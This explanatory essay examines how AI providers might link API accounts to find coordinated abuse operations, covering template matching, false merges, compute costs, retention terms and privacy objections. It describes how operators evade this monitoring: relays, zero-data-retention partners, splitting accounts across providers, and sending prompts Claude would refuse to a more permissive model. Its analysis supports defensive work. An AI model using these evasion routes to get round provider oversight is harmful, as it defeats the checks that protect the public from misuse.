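Around 1960, the mathematicians Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi showed that connected groups in a large network of random links stay small until the average number of links per point passes one, when a giant group abruptly forms. The rule that wrongly linked one pair in a million was exactly at this threshold. At an average of 1.5 false links per account, the giant group would contain about 58 per cent of all accounts, and at an average of two, about 80 per cent.

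In practice, false links concentrate around popular tools, which can be worse than if they were random. If 200,000 accounts send the same harness prompt, matching on it creates nearly 20 billion pairs and immediately puts all 200,000 accounts in one group.

### Limiting the chains

A program could ignore links from a known harness or relay, which would keep the florist out of the group. It could also stop after a fixed number of steps from an account that investigators have confirmed as abusive, or require a new account to match several members of a group before joining.

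Each of these limits splits some real operations, because chaining connects accounts whose direct matches the program missed. When both signals are required, the program in the earlier example finds only 5 per cent of related pairs, so each account in a 50-account operation has about 2.5 correct links on average. If these links fall at random, following every chain gathers about 44 of the 50 accounts. But about 15 accounts have fewer than two links, so requiring two would exclude at least those. Requiring matches with half the group would exclude almost every account.

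A limit on distance causes investigators to miss accounts when an operation keeps replacing them. Suppose an operation replaces its accounts in five batches of ten, and each batch's template resembles only those of the batches just before and after it. If investigators start from the first batch and stop after two steps, they find three batches, or 30 accounts. They therefore recover 435 of the operation's 1,225 pairs of accounts, or 36 per cent.

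A reasonable compromise is to follow long chains when looking for leads and only short ones when deciding whom to suspend. An analyst might then look at the florist's account, but she wouldn't lose it because of a long chain.

### Removing standard text

A provider can also remove standard text, such as the agent platform's instructions, before comparing accounts. It would need a library of prompts from harnesses, gateways, tutorials and public collections, including older versions, since not everyone updates their software.

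If the library contains Claude Code's prompt but not a copy with renamed tools, subtraction leaves the new tool names and a few words around them. Every user of the copied harness then has the same leftover text, which looks like a private template. To prevent this, the library has to include modified copies too, or the program has to discard leftover text below a minimum length.

Removing too much is just as easy. A rule that automatically deleted any passage sent by more than 1,000 accounts would have deleted Alibaba's fixed prompt, which more than 3,500 accounts sent at the campaign's peak. Someone should check where a common passage comes from before adding it to the library.

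Subtraction also leaves nothing to match when an operation uses an unmodified harness and puts its own instructions in ordinary messages. The provider then has to look for templates in those messages or use evidence other than text.

### Giving rare templates more weight

Instead of deleting common text, a provider can make it count for less. The usual weight for a piece of text is

*w* = ln(*N*/*df*)

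where *N* is the number of accounts and *df*, the document frequency, is the number of accounts in which the text appears. (This is the same idea as adding a point for each factor of ten, with a different logarithm.) In a population of one million accounts:

| Template | Accounts that send it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt of a popular harness | 200,000 | 1.6 |
| Alibaba's fixed prompt, at the campaign's size | 3,500 | 5.7 |
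| Private template of a small operation | 12 | 11.3 |

The small operation's template counts about seven times as much as the harness prompt. A program can still go wrong if it adds up the weights of texts that come from the same tool. If the harness sends seven standard texts and the program scores each one, two strangers who both use it get 7 × 1.6, or about 11, which is roughly the weight of the small operation's template. The program should count all the texts from one tool as a single match.

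Weighting favours large operations over small ones, as the table shows, because an operation that opens thousands of accounts makes its own template look popular. A provider can partly correct this by counting established customers instead of accounts. A prompt that 3,500 long-standing businesses send is probably standard text. If 3,500 accounts with disposable email addresses all start sending a prompt in the same month, that prompt deserves a closer look.

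New products cause false merges. On the day a harness launches, perhaps only 12 accounts send its prompt, so the program gives that prompt the same weight as a private template. Waiting a few weeks would show whether the prompt spreads to more accounts, but an operation could do a lot in that time.

### Review, graded action and appeal

After these steps, a person can review the remaining pairs. At ten minutes per pair, reviewing every template match in the earlier example would take about 84,000 hours, while reviewing only the pairs that also share a payment card would take about 460 hours. Much of this work would overlap, since one decision about a tool can settle thousands of pairs.

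Identical prompts look like proof of a common author when shown side by side, so reviewers should also see how many other accounts send the text, whether it appears in a public repository, and what each account does with the answers. If a zero-data-retention contract prevents the provider from storing the prompts, reviewers may have only hashes and account records, and should require stronger evidence from the account records.

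The provider can then match its response to the evidence. A template match alone might justify closer monitoring, while a second signal with an independent cause might justify an identity check. A ban should normally require abuse in the account itself, or strong evidence that the people behind a confirmed operation control it. Anthropic already uses identity checks for suspected resale and for accounts that appear to operate from unsupported countries, and bans accounts that fail them.

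Correctly linking accounts doesn't show that they all did the same thing. In a case involving a Russian drone swarm, Anthropic identified nine accounts that belonged to one freelance team, and eight of them had done only ordinary freelance work. The team was breaking the rules anyway, because it had evaded Anthropic's geographic restrictions. If a similar team were in a supported country, deciding what to do about the eight accounts would be much harder.

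Caution about merging accounts gives real operators more time. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind another relay platform for researchers, the operator regained access within days. An operator can also use a warning to work out which accounts to abandon. An operation that rents identities may pass the check and continue as several apparently separate customers.

Appeals can correct some of the remaining errors. Anthropic lets banned customers submit a form if they log in with the banned account. To contest a false merge, the customer would have to know roughly what the accusation was. If the provider told the florist that it believes she is connected to another customer, rather than only that she "violated the usage policy", she could explain which software she uses. The provider could do this without naming the other customer or revealing the exact signal.

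### Wrongful bans

Providers sometimes suspend innocent customers, but none of the published examples clearly resulted from template matching. The closest example came in January 2026, when Anthropic tightened its safeguards against outside harnesses that imitated Claude Code. VentureBeat reported that the change automatically banned some users for triggering abuse filters, which Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, acknowledged was a mistake. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), he said that the harnesses produced unusual traffic without the usage data Claude Code normally sends, and that Anthropic had lifted all the bans it knew of.

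These users had the same software as the accounts Anthropic wanted to stop, and many may not have known how it logged in. Anthropic banned them because of how their traffic looked, but there is no sign that it mistook them for a single operation. An automated rule about shared software can quickly affect people who only installed it.

Three months later, Anthropic suspended the organisation account of Belo, a financial technology company, and more than 60 employees lost access. Tom's Hardware reported that the company regained access and that the only apparent explanation was a false positive, probably from an automated system. An OECD database entry, *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026), parts of which are labelled "AI generated", treats the restored access as confirmation that the system had malfunctioned. Neither source explains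 what triggered the suspension. The incident shows how much damage one wrong decision about an organisation can do, and a false merge could spread that damage to several.

Google had a similar problem with Antigravity, its coding tool. In *Suspended from Antigravity & Gemini Code Assist*, the user vrbarros guessed that the security system had mistaken several simultaneous chats for a bot. A reply on Google's developer forum mentioned a "system-wide automated unban" for affected accounts, which suggests that many people had the same problem.

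Anthropic (2026) reports banning 11.4 million accounts in total between January and June 2026, up from 690,000 in the same months of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). In the 2026 period it received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, equal to 10.6 per cent of appeals and 0.37 per cent of bans. For the second half of 2024, Anthropic (2025) reported 36,000 appeals and 1,500 overturned bans, or 4.2 per cent of appeals.

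Neither percentage is the rate of wrongful bans, because some innocent customers never appeal and Anthropic may reject some who do. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as Anthropic overturned appealed ones, there would have been about 1.2 million mistakes in six months. The real number is probably much lower, because innocent customers have far more reason to appeal than the owners of throwaway accounts.

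The totals also combine every cause, from unsupported locations to repeated policy violations. To learn how often links between accounts lead to wrongful bans, Anthropic would have to separately count the bans that relied on a link and have someone recheck a random sample of them, whether or not the customer had appealed.

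## What matching costs at provider scale and what it misses

Wrongful bans harm customers. The provider pays for computing and for staff to review the results. Providers don't publish these costs, so the figures below are illustrative estimates for an imaginary provider that handles one billion API requests a day and tries to link the accounts behind them.

A billion requests a day is a realistic volume. OpenAI said in October 2025 that its API was processing more than 6 billion tokens a minute, or about 8.6 trillion a day. At an assumed average of 5,000 tokens per request, that is about 1.7 billion requests a day, and traffic has probably grown since. The Alibaba campaign, with nearly 3 million exchanges a day at its peak, would have made up about 0.3 per cent of the hypothetical provider's traffic.

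### Checking every request

Hashing system prompts costs very little. A billion prompts a day, averaging 8,000 characters each, would come to about 8 terabytes. One processor core can hash about a gigabyte a second, so it would finish a day's prompts in a little over two hours. Masking the slots first might take 100 times as long, or about 220 core-hours, which would cost about $11 at 5 cents per core-hour.

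Prompt caching already uses a similar comparison, because the provider has to recognise when a prompt opens with the same text as an earlier one. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company holds cryptographic hashes in memory for caching and deletes them soon after the cache expires. Those hashes would work poorly for linking accounts, because caching needs an exact match and the prompts for Dana and Colin differ at the third word.

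The next step is to embed each request. Assume an encoder, a model that turns text into an embedding, with 22 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Each parameter takes part in about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. Reading 250 tokens of every request therefore takes

2 × 22,000,000 × 250 × 1,000,000,000 = 1.1 × 10¹⁹ operations

A graphics processor (GPU) that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second, well below the peak speed of current data-centre chips, takes about 31 hours to do this. At $3 an hour, that costs $92.

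Suppose each embedding has 384 four-byte numbers. A day's embeddings then take up about 1.5 TB, and a month's about 46 TB. At $20 per TB per month, storing a month's embeddings would cost about $31 a day.

Comparing the embeddings is far more expensive than making them. One comparison takes about 768 operations, so comparing a day's billion requests with the 30 billion from the previous month takes 2.3 × 10²² operations, or 64,000 GPU-hours. That costs $192,000 a day and requires nearly 2,700 GPUs running continuously.

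The provider could also have a language model judge every request. If the judge reads 1,000 tokens per request at $0.10 per million tokens, it costs $100,000 a day. It would still miss Dana and Colin if it read their requests separately.

Finally, people have to look at the results. Reviewing 1,000 clusters of accounts every day at 30 minutes each takes 500 hours a day, which requires 100 reviewers working 35 hours a week. At $60 an hour, this costs $30,000 a day.

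### What a cascade saves

A cascade applies the steps that need little compute to all the traffic and the compute-heavy steps only to what is left. For example, masking might reduce the day's billion requests to 10 million distinct templates, of which only 1 million are new to the provider.

1. The program masks and hashes every system prompt.
2. It looks up each hash. If the template is already known, it adds the account to that template's list and stops.
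3. It embeds one example of each new template, which takes a GPU less than two minutes.
4. It searches the stored templates for near neighbours, and drops those that belong to known harnesses or to a single account.
5. A language model compares the 20,000 pairs that remain, reading 2,000 tokens for each.
6. People review the 1,000 clusters that the judge considers most suspicious.

| Step | Daily cost, every request | Daily cost, cascade |
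|---|---|---|
| Mask and hash | $11 | $11 |
| Embed | $92 | less than $1 |
| Store 30 days of embeddings | $31 | less than $1 |
| Search 30 days of embeddings exactly | $192,000 | less than $1 |
| Language-model judge | $100,000 | $4 |
| Human review | $30,000 | $30,000 |

The cascade cuts the total cost from about $322,000 a day to about $30,000, and nearly all of the remaining cost is staff time. The exact savings depend on the invented numbers of templates and pairs, but human review would still account for most of the cost if both were ten times larger.

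The provider should therefore spend more on the judge. If it uses a model that costs 50 times as much, at $5 per million tokens, and the model reads 10,000 tokens for each pair, the judge costs $1,000 a day. Each cluster costs $30 to review, so the better judge pays for itself if it correctly dismisses 34 of the 1,000 clusters.

A cascade can drop true matches at every step, and the losses multiply. If the search, the filter, the judge and the reviewers each keep 95 per cent of the true matches that reach them, only 81 per cent get through all four (0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81).

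The cascade also saves compute because many prompts repeat. Its second step would drop an operation that uses a harness's standard prompt and puts its own instructions in ordinary messages. To catch that operation, the provider would have to run the cascade on messages too. If 600 million of the day's messages were unique, the provider would have 600 times as many texts to embed and search.

### Approximate search and the neighbours it misses

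For a million new templates, the provider can afford an exact search. For hundreds of millions of messages or responses it would need approximate nearest-neighbour search, which examines only the part of the index where close matches are likely. (Locality-sensitive hashing does much the same for shingles.)

One common method divides the stored embeddings into cells, each with a central point. Suppose the index holds 30 billion embeddings in a million cells of 30,000. For each new text, the program compares the embedding with the million central points, picks the 20 nearest cells and searches only those. This takes 1.6 million comparisons per text instead of 30 billion, about 19,000 times fewer. By this count, the 64,000 GPU-hours fall to about three and a half, although fetching the data from memory would add to that.

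The program misses any neighbour in a cell it doesn't open. Dana's posts had the embedding (4, 3) and Colin's had (3, 4), which are almost identical, with a similarity of 0.96. Suppose there are two cells, with central points at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Dana's embedding has a similarity of 0.8 to the first point and 0.6 to the second, and Colin's has the reverse, so they fall in different cells. A program that opens only the nearest cell would never compare them. Opening both cells would find the match but take twice as much computation.

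Another method links each stored embedding to some of its neighbours. The search starts at one embedding and repeatedly moves to the linked embedding closest to the new text, stopping when no link leads closer. It can miss the best match if reaching it would require first moving farther from the new text.

With either method, recall is the share of the true nearest neighbours that the search finds. The provider can measure it by running an exact search for a small sample of texts. An exact search for 1,000 texts against 30 billion takes a GPU about four minutes.

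Imperfect recall harms the detection of small operations most. At 90 per cent recall, an operation with two templates has a 10 per cent chance of going unlinked, because there is only one pair to find. If an operation has ten similar templates, the search would have to miss all nine pairs that include a given template to leave that template out.

### How far back the index must reach

A match is possible only if the index still holds the earlier text. Suppose two accounts each send a batch of posts every 60 days on average, at random times. The chance that an index covering *W* days holds a batch from a given account is

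1 − *e*^(−*W*/60)

A 30-day index has a 39 per cent chance of holding a batch from a given account and about a 15 per cent chance of holding batches from both. With a 180-day index, those chances rise to 95 and 90 per cent. Over a year, even the 30-day index would provide several chances to link the two accounts, but a campaign that runs for a few weeks before an election may offer only one.

A 30-day index makes it easy to catch operators who return within days of a ban and keep their prompts. But Anthropic says the Russian freelance team created its accounts between late 2025 and early 2026 and did not start the drone project until mid-May. By then, a 30-day index would have held nothing from the months when the accounts were new.

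Extending the index to cover a longer period would cost the provider little. Embeddings for a million new templates a day take up 1.5 gigabytes daily, or about 560 gigabytes a year, which fits on one ordinary disk. The provider's promises about how long it keeps customer data limit how far back the index can go.

### Retention terms

Anthropic and OpenAI both limit storage of API content to 30 days, with exceptions. The table gives the terms as of November 2026, apart from Anthropic's standard terms, which come from its *How long do you store my organization's data?* and date from June.

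| Arrangement | Ordinary requests | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, standard API | Deletes content within 30 days | Keeps content longer if needed to enforce its usage policy; flagged content up to 2 years and classifier scores up to 7 |
| Anthropic, zero data retention | Stores nothing after returning the response | Flagged content up to 2 years |
| Anthropic, Mythos-class models | Keeps content for 30 days | Allows zero data retention only by express permission |
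| OpenAI, standard API | Keeps abuse-monitoring logs up to 30 days | Longer if the law requires it or to protect its services or others from harm |
| OpenAI, zero data retention | Leaves content out of those logs | Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material |

Anthropic's developer documentation also says that it does not retain conversation content "by default", which seems to contradict the 30-day retention. The same documentation calls the 30-day setting "standard data retention", so the phrase may refer only to what individual API features store.

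OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention from a specific customer on particular models when it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It can then keep content that its classifiers flag and have people review it. But it must first notify the customer in writing, and an operation that received the notice would know to move.

These exceptions mostly cover content that already looks harmful. A provider can keep the template of a confirmed operation for years and search for it in new accounts, but it can't keep a complaint about bus fares that long, because no classifier would flag it. If an account stops making requests before anyone suspects it, the provider deletes its text a month later.

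The terms are less clear about hashes and embeddings. OpenAI's abuse logs can include metadata derived from customers' content, such as classifier outputs, and the 30-day limit applies to the logs as a whole. Neither company says whether it would treat the hash of a masked prompt as content or metadata.

Even under zero data retention, a formal JSON schema that a developer supplies for the response can outlast the request. Anthropic caches the schema for up to 24 hours after its last use. OpenAI's rules on where data may be stored list such schemas as system data, separate from customer content. An operation's field names could therefore remain available for comparison after its posts are gone. But Anthropic says it retains only what a feature needs to work, so using the cache to look for related accounts would be hard to reconcile with that promise.

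### A platform that used zero data retention to hide

In May 2026, Anthropic's biological safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity. Investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. According to Anthropic, the platform sent its traffic through US infrastructure and used a zero-data-retention service to hide the content.

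The investigators could see some of the operation because its developers had also used Claude outside that service, through resellers and accounts with fake identities. After the bans, the developers returned under new identities, and their customers kept using Claude through partners with zero data retention.

Such partners matter because throwaway accounts can't easily get the arrangement. Anthropic enables it separately for each organisation through its sales staff, and OpenAI also requires approval. An operation is therefore more likely to become a customer of a company that already has it. The provider then sees only one approved account. It has no stored prompts to tell that account's customers apart, so it depends on the partner to notice abuse.

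Some matching is still possible under zero data retention. A program can hash a prompt while the model is answering it, compare the hash with a list of templates from confirmed operations, and then discard the hash. This finds known templates without storing any customer's text. It can't discover a new operation, because that requires keeping something from one account until a similar prompt arrives from another.

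### Clouds, competitors and private models

Cloud companies also sell access to the models, and who holds the data depends on which service the customer uses. On Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic handles the retained data. On Amazon Bedrock, Amazon processes it, and even the 30 days of content that must be retained for Mythos-class models stays in Amazon's environment, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. An operation with an account on each service could send the same template through both, and no single company would be able to compare the two accounts.

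Microsoft's arrangement for OpenAI's models has been similar. Singh (2025), a moderator on Microsoft's forum, wrote in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025* that Azure kept prompts for up to 30 days to detect abuse and that OpenAI could not access them.

Relays also exploit cloud platforms. Okta, a company that sells login and identity software, examined a relay called Poison Claude, which had 881 registered users in 2026. The relay advertised that it pooled accounts holding free credit, such as the $100 that Amazon gave new customers to spend on Bedrock, and charged 5 to 15 per cent of the official price. Amazon would hold the registration records for those accounts and would have to do the search, though Anthropic might know which templates to look for.

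When an operation uses several providers, each provider can link only the accounts in its own traffic. An operation with 12 accounts has 66 pairs to link. If it divides the accounts equally among three providers, each provider has four accounts, which form six pairs, so the three providers together can find at most 18 of the 66 pairs, or 27 per cent.

A customer may also split its work between providers deliberately. When Claude would refuse a prompt, the biology platform sent it to a competitor's more permissive model, and the platform's developers wrote a test that failed if any such prompt reached Claude. Anthropic would then have received mostly the harmless part of the work, and the competitor would have received the rest without the context. Anthropic shared its findings with the affected companies, which was probably the only way for any of them to see both parts.

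Anyone can download an open-weight model's files, and when an operation runs the model on its own computers, nobody outside the operation sees the requests. Anthropic found a China-based actor who used Claude to build software for choosing air-defence targets and connected that software to a model on an internal network. Anthropic could see the actor building the software but not what the actor later asked the private model.

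A persona network could make the same move more easily, since short complaints about parking don't require the best model. It might use a commercial model to write and test its template, then produce the posts privately. The provider would see a few dozen requests from one account and have nothing to match them with.

### The privacy objection

Comparing customers' prompts may be wrong even when a provider can do it. A law firm's prompts may contain privileged material, and a start-up's system prompt may be most of its product. Comparing them means using one customer's confidential text to decide whether to suspect another. The stored text can also leak, and a court may order the provider to hand it over. A government could demand that the provider use its system for detecting coordinated propaganda to find dissidents who coordinate with each other.

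Companies also have obligations to their own clients. Anthropic consulted more than 100 business customers and found that they had to notify clients and revise contracts each time they trusted a new company with data. In some industries, rules also restrict who may read the data.

Anthropic argues in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that sophisticated misuse can span many sessions and accounts. Some abuse can't be seen in a single request, so detection requires storing data long enough to correlate it "across time and accounts". The company adds that monitoring also protects customers by revealing when someone has stolen their credentials. Anthropic lets only a small group of approved staff read retained conversations, for example after an automated flag, and records each access in a log they can't alter.

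Dana and Colin show that the argument for correlation is sound, but it doesn't establish that the provider needs to keep every customer's full text for 30 days. The cascade found candidates using hashes and one example per template, and needed longer passages only for the 20,000 pairs that reached the judge.

### Partial answers

Both companies have proposed leaving the text with the customer. In Anthropic's version, customers can store their data in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of traffic and send any warnings directly to the customer. OpenAI calls its version Private Safety Processing. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company's systems look for patterns across related interactions, and its staff receive only the category and severity of an alert.

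The plans answer much of the objection about human readers, although software still has to decrypt the text to scan it. They are less obviously useful for linking accounts, because if each customer's prompts stay in separate storage, something still has to compare one store's contents with another's. OpenAI mentions bad actors who "coordinate across accounts" but does not explain how its system would connect different customers' accounts. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse without looking at your data* noted how little was known about OpenAI's handling of false positives.

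Anthropic's version has a further problem if the customer is running the operation, because the warning then goes to the people it is about. That is unlikely among the banks and large companies that helped design the system, but it would matter more if Anthropic offered the same terms to small resellers.

Special hardware might allow comparison across customers. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, by the OpenAI engineer Tetali, discusses confidential computing, which protects data from the machine's operator while a program is using it, and remote attestation, which lets outsiders verify what program is running. In principle, such a program could compare two customers' prompts and reveal only that they share a rare template. Tetali lists software updates and appeals among the unsolved problems. Appeals would be difficult because nobody at the provider could read the text behind an accusation.

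A simpler measure is the keyed hash, which mixes a secret number (the key) into the calculation. Someone who steals the table can't test guesses against it without the key. The provider holds the key, so this protects customers more against thieves than against the provider. If the provider replaces the key every month and destroys the old one, it can no longer compare this month's prompts with last month's. That would enforce a time limit on matching, but it would also miss slow operations whose matching prompts fall in different months.

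A provider that deletes prompts but keeps their embeddings still has much of the information in those prompts. John Morris and colleagues showed in 2023 that a program can often reconstruct a short text exactly from its embedding.

The least intrusive option is to search only for shared indicators, such as the template hashes of confirmed operations. The provider then compares each customer's prompts only with known abuse, not with other customers' prompts. This works under zero data retention, and a cloud company could do it without giving the model's developer any data. However, it can only find accounts linked to operations that someone has already discovered.

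### The hidden marker in Claude Code

Anthropic also tried adding its own signal to prompts. The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* describes a feature that, according to a Reddit user, had been in Claude Code since version 2.1.91, released on 2 April 2026. When a user sent requests through a proxy, the program checked for signs of a connection with China, such as the computer's time zone, a Chinese web address or a link to a Chinese AI company. It then recorded the result in barely perceptible changes to the system prompt.

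The attraction for Anthropic is easy to see. A relay can hide its customers' addresses and payment details, but if it forwards their prompts unchanged, the marker goes with them. (A matching program that normalises text might erase the marker, so it would have to read it first.)

Two developers who examined the code objected mainly to the secrecy. Thereallo (2026) found that the marker was inactive for people who connected to Anthropic directly but affected those who used a custom address, including companies with internal gateways and researchers with unusual set-ups. Changing the time zone or the server's name defeated it, so Thereallo thought it would mostly catch developers with legitimate reasons for their configuration, and argued that the check could have been explicit.

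Vincent Schmalbach accepted that Anthropic had real reasons to care about unofficial routes, but he considered hiding a signal in the prompt a breach of trust. He inspected the program without capturing live traffic, and noted that whether the signal reached Anthropic depended on the router between them.

The objection here is that the customer's own software added information about the customer without notifying them. This differs from the objection to comparing prompts, because a customer who sends a system prompt knows what it says, even if the provider later uses it for an unexpected purpose.

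After the protests, Anthropic began to remove the feature. Okta reports that the company said it had developed other detection methods.
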